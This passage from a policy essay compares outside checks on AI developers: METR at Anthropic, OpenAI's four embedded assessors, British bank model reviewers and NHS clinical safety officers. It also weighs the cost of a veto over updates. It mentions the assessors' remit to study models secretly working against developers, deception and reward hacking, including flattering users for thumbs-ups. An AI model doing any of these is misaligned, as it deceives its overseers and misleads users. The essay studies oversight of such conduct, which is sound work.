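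An assessment of satisfaction tuning would probably face the same obstacle. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep their reward weights secret, so an assessor might conclude that a developer gives thumbs-ups too much weight but be unable to publish the actual weight.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that the arrangement can work, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR has since published conclusions that were awkward for the company. But the last objection still holds, because Anthropic decides what to do about any problem METR reports publicly.

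### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
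| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a second assessment of its monitoring planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks, with no results published on models that only OpenAI uses |

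Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version.

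OpenAI has given up some control over what its outside assessors publish. Under contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing anything. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI is now not allowed to ask Apollo Research to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

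Assessors still have much less access than employees. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. That would seriously limit a study of tone, because the employees who worried about HH discussed it in a Slack channel. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

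None of the four published scopes mentions sycophancy or satisfaction tuning. Transluce's comes closest because it covers reward hacking, which would include flattering people for thumbs-ups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training incentives, but only to find out whether they encourage models to subvert human control.

Still, the Transluce agreement combines several features that worked in other industries. An outside group makes its own measurements without a fee from the company, and its complete findings go to a committee that can stop a release. OpenAI could extend the agreement to sycophancy. It would also need to schedule the work before a launch, because a report that arrives afterward can only help with the next version.

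Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programs may achieve little if their findings do not affect decisions. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally responsible for responding to the findings, and publish a plan for the recommendations it accepts.

The law requires some outside checking, but for other risks. Under Illinois' SB 315, large developers must hire an auditor every year to check that they comply with rules on catastrophic risk. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to using qualified outside evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, neither would make a developer measure how often its assistant agrees with a user's mistake.

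### Reviewers at banks and hospitals

Some businesses that deploy assistants already employ people to challenge software. US bank regulators' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) set out the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand a model and can get it changed. It recommends separating these people from the model's developers, giving them explicit authority, and paying them in a way that supports honest criticism.

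The 2011 guidance was written for models that produce numbers, such as the chance that a borrower will default, so a customer-service chatbot might fall outside it. The British Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for large banks, in effect since May 2024, also cover models whose output is not a number. They require each bank to make a senior manager responsible for model risk.

A British bank's reviewers could therefore test an assistant before customers use it. An assistant that reassures people with wrong answers might pass if the bank tells reviewers that its purpose is to raise customer satisfaction, but it should fail if they are told its purpose is to explain the bank's products correctly.

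Hospitals in England have a closer equivalent. An NHS standard, DCB0160, requires any organization that introduces clinical software to appoint a registered clinician as its clinical safety officer. The organization lists the ways the software could harm patients, decides how to reduce each risk, and sets out its reasoning in a safety case. A companion standard, DCB0129, places similar duties on the manufacturer.

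This method can turn a vague, subjective worry that a chatbot is "too agreeable" into a testable hazard with a likely cause and a possible fix. For example, the hazard might be that the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain he is probably right to blame indigestion. However, the standards don't cover people who ask ChatGPT about their symptoms at home, and there is little evidence yet on how well either system works for AI assistants.

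The table compares these arrangements on the five features from the previous section.

| Structure | Power to stop a release | Who the checkers answer to | Pay | Independent measurement | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes | The foundation's board | Unclear | Receives some assessors' full findings | Agreements with two attorneys general |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through the directors it elects | Its own trustees | Trustees may not directly own company stock | Unclear | Anthropic's corporate documents |
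| METR at Anthropic | No | METR | Evaluators should hold no Anthropic equity | Yes, with broad access | Mainly a voluntary agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Transluce | No fee from OpenAI | Yes, on agreed models | Mainly a voluntary agreement |
| Model reviewers at large British banks | Depends on the bank | Managers separate from the developers | The bank | Yes | Regulator's principles |
| Clinical safety officers in England | Can withhold approval of the safety case | The hospital's senior managers | The hospital | Depends on the hospital | NHS standards under an act of Parliament |

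Most other companies that deploy AI, such as retailers and airlines, have no comparable rule. A retailer can put an assistant on its website without anyone outside the product team checking its answers.

### Would a veto do more harm than good?

The main objection to a strong veto is that experts would stop too many good updates. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious flaw, and testers object to 80 percent of the flawed updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. They will object to 4 flawed updates and 19 sound ones, so the chance that an update they object to is really flawed is

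4 ÷ (4 + 19) ≈ 0.17

If every objection blocked a release, more than four in five of the blocked updates would have been fine. Users would wait longer for improvements, including corrections to wrong answers.

Experts might also impose their own taste, especially since they disagree about what sycophancy is. A reviewer who finds warmth embarrassing could remove it, even though lonely or anxious people value it.

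A company can address much of this by letting an objection trigger a test instead of a ban. In the same example, suppose the test catches 90 percent of the flawed updates that reach it and clears 90 percent of the sound ones. The company would then block about 3.6 flawed updates and 1.9 sound ones. That is slightly fewer flawed updates than an absolute veto would block, but only a tenth as many sound ones.

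The grounds for blocking can also be narrow. A reviewer could be allowed to block a version that makes more factual errors or abandons more correct answers under pressure, but not one that uses emojis or sounds cheerful. Since an assistant can be both warm and accurate, such a rule would leave most decisions about personality to the product team and users.

When an update goes wrong, a company should be able to restore the previous version without waiting for a review, as OpenAI did in April 2025. But the previous version may have its own faults, as GG, the version OpenAI restored, did, so the reviewer should still test it after it is restored.
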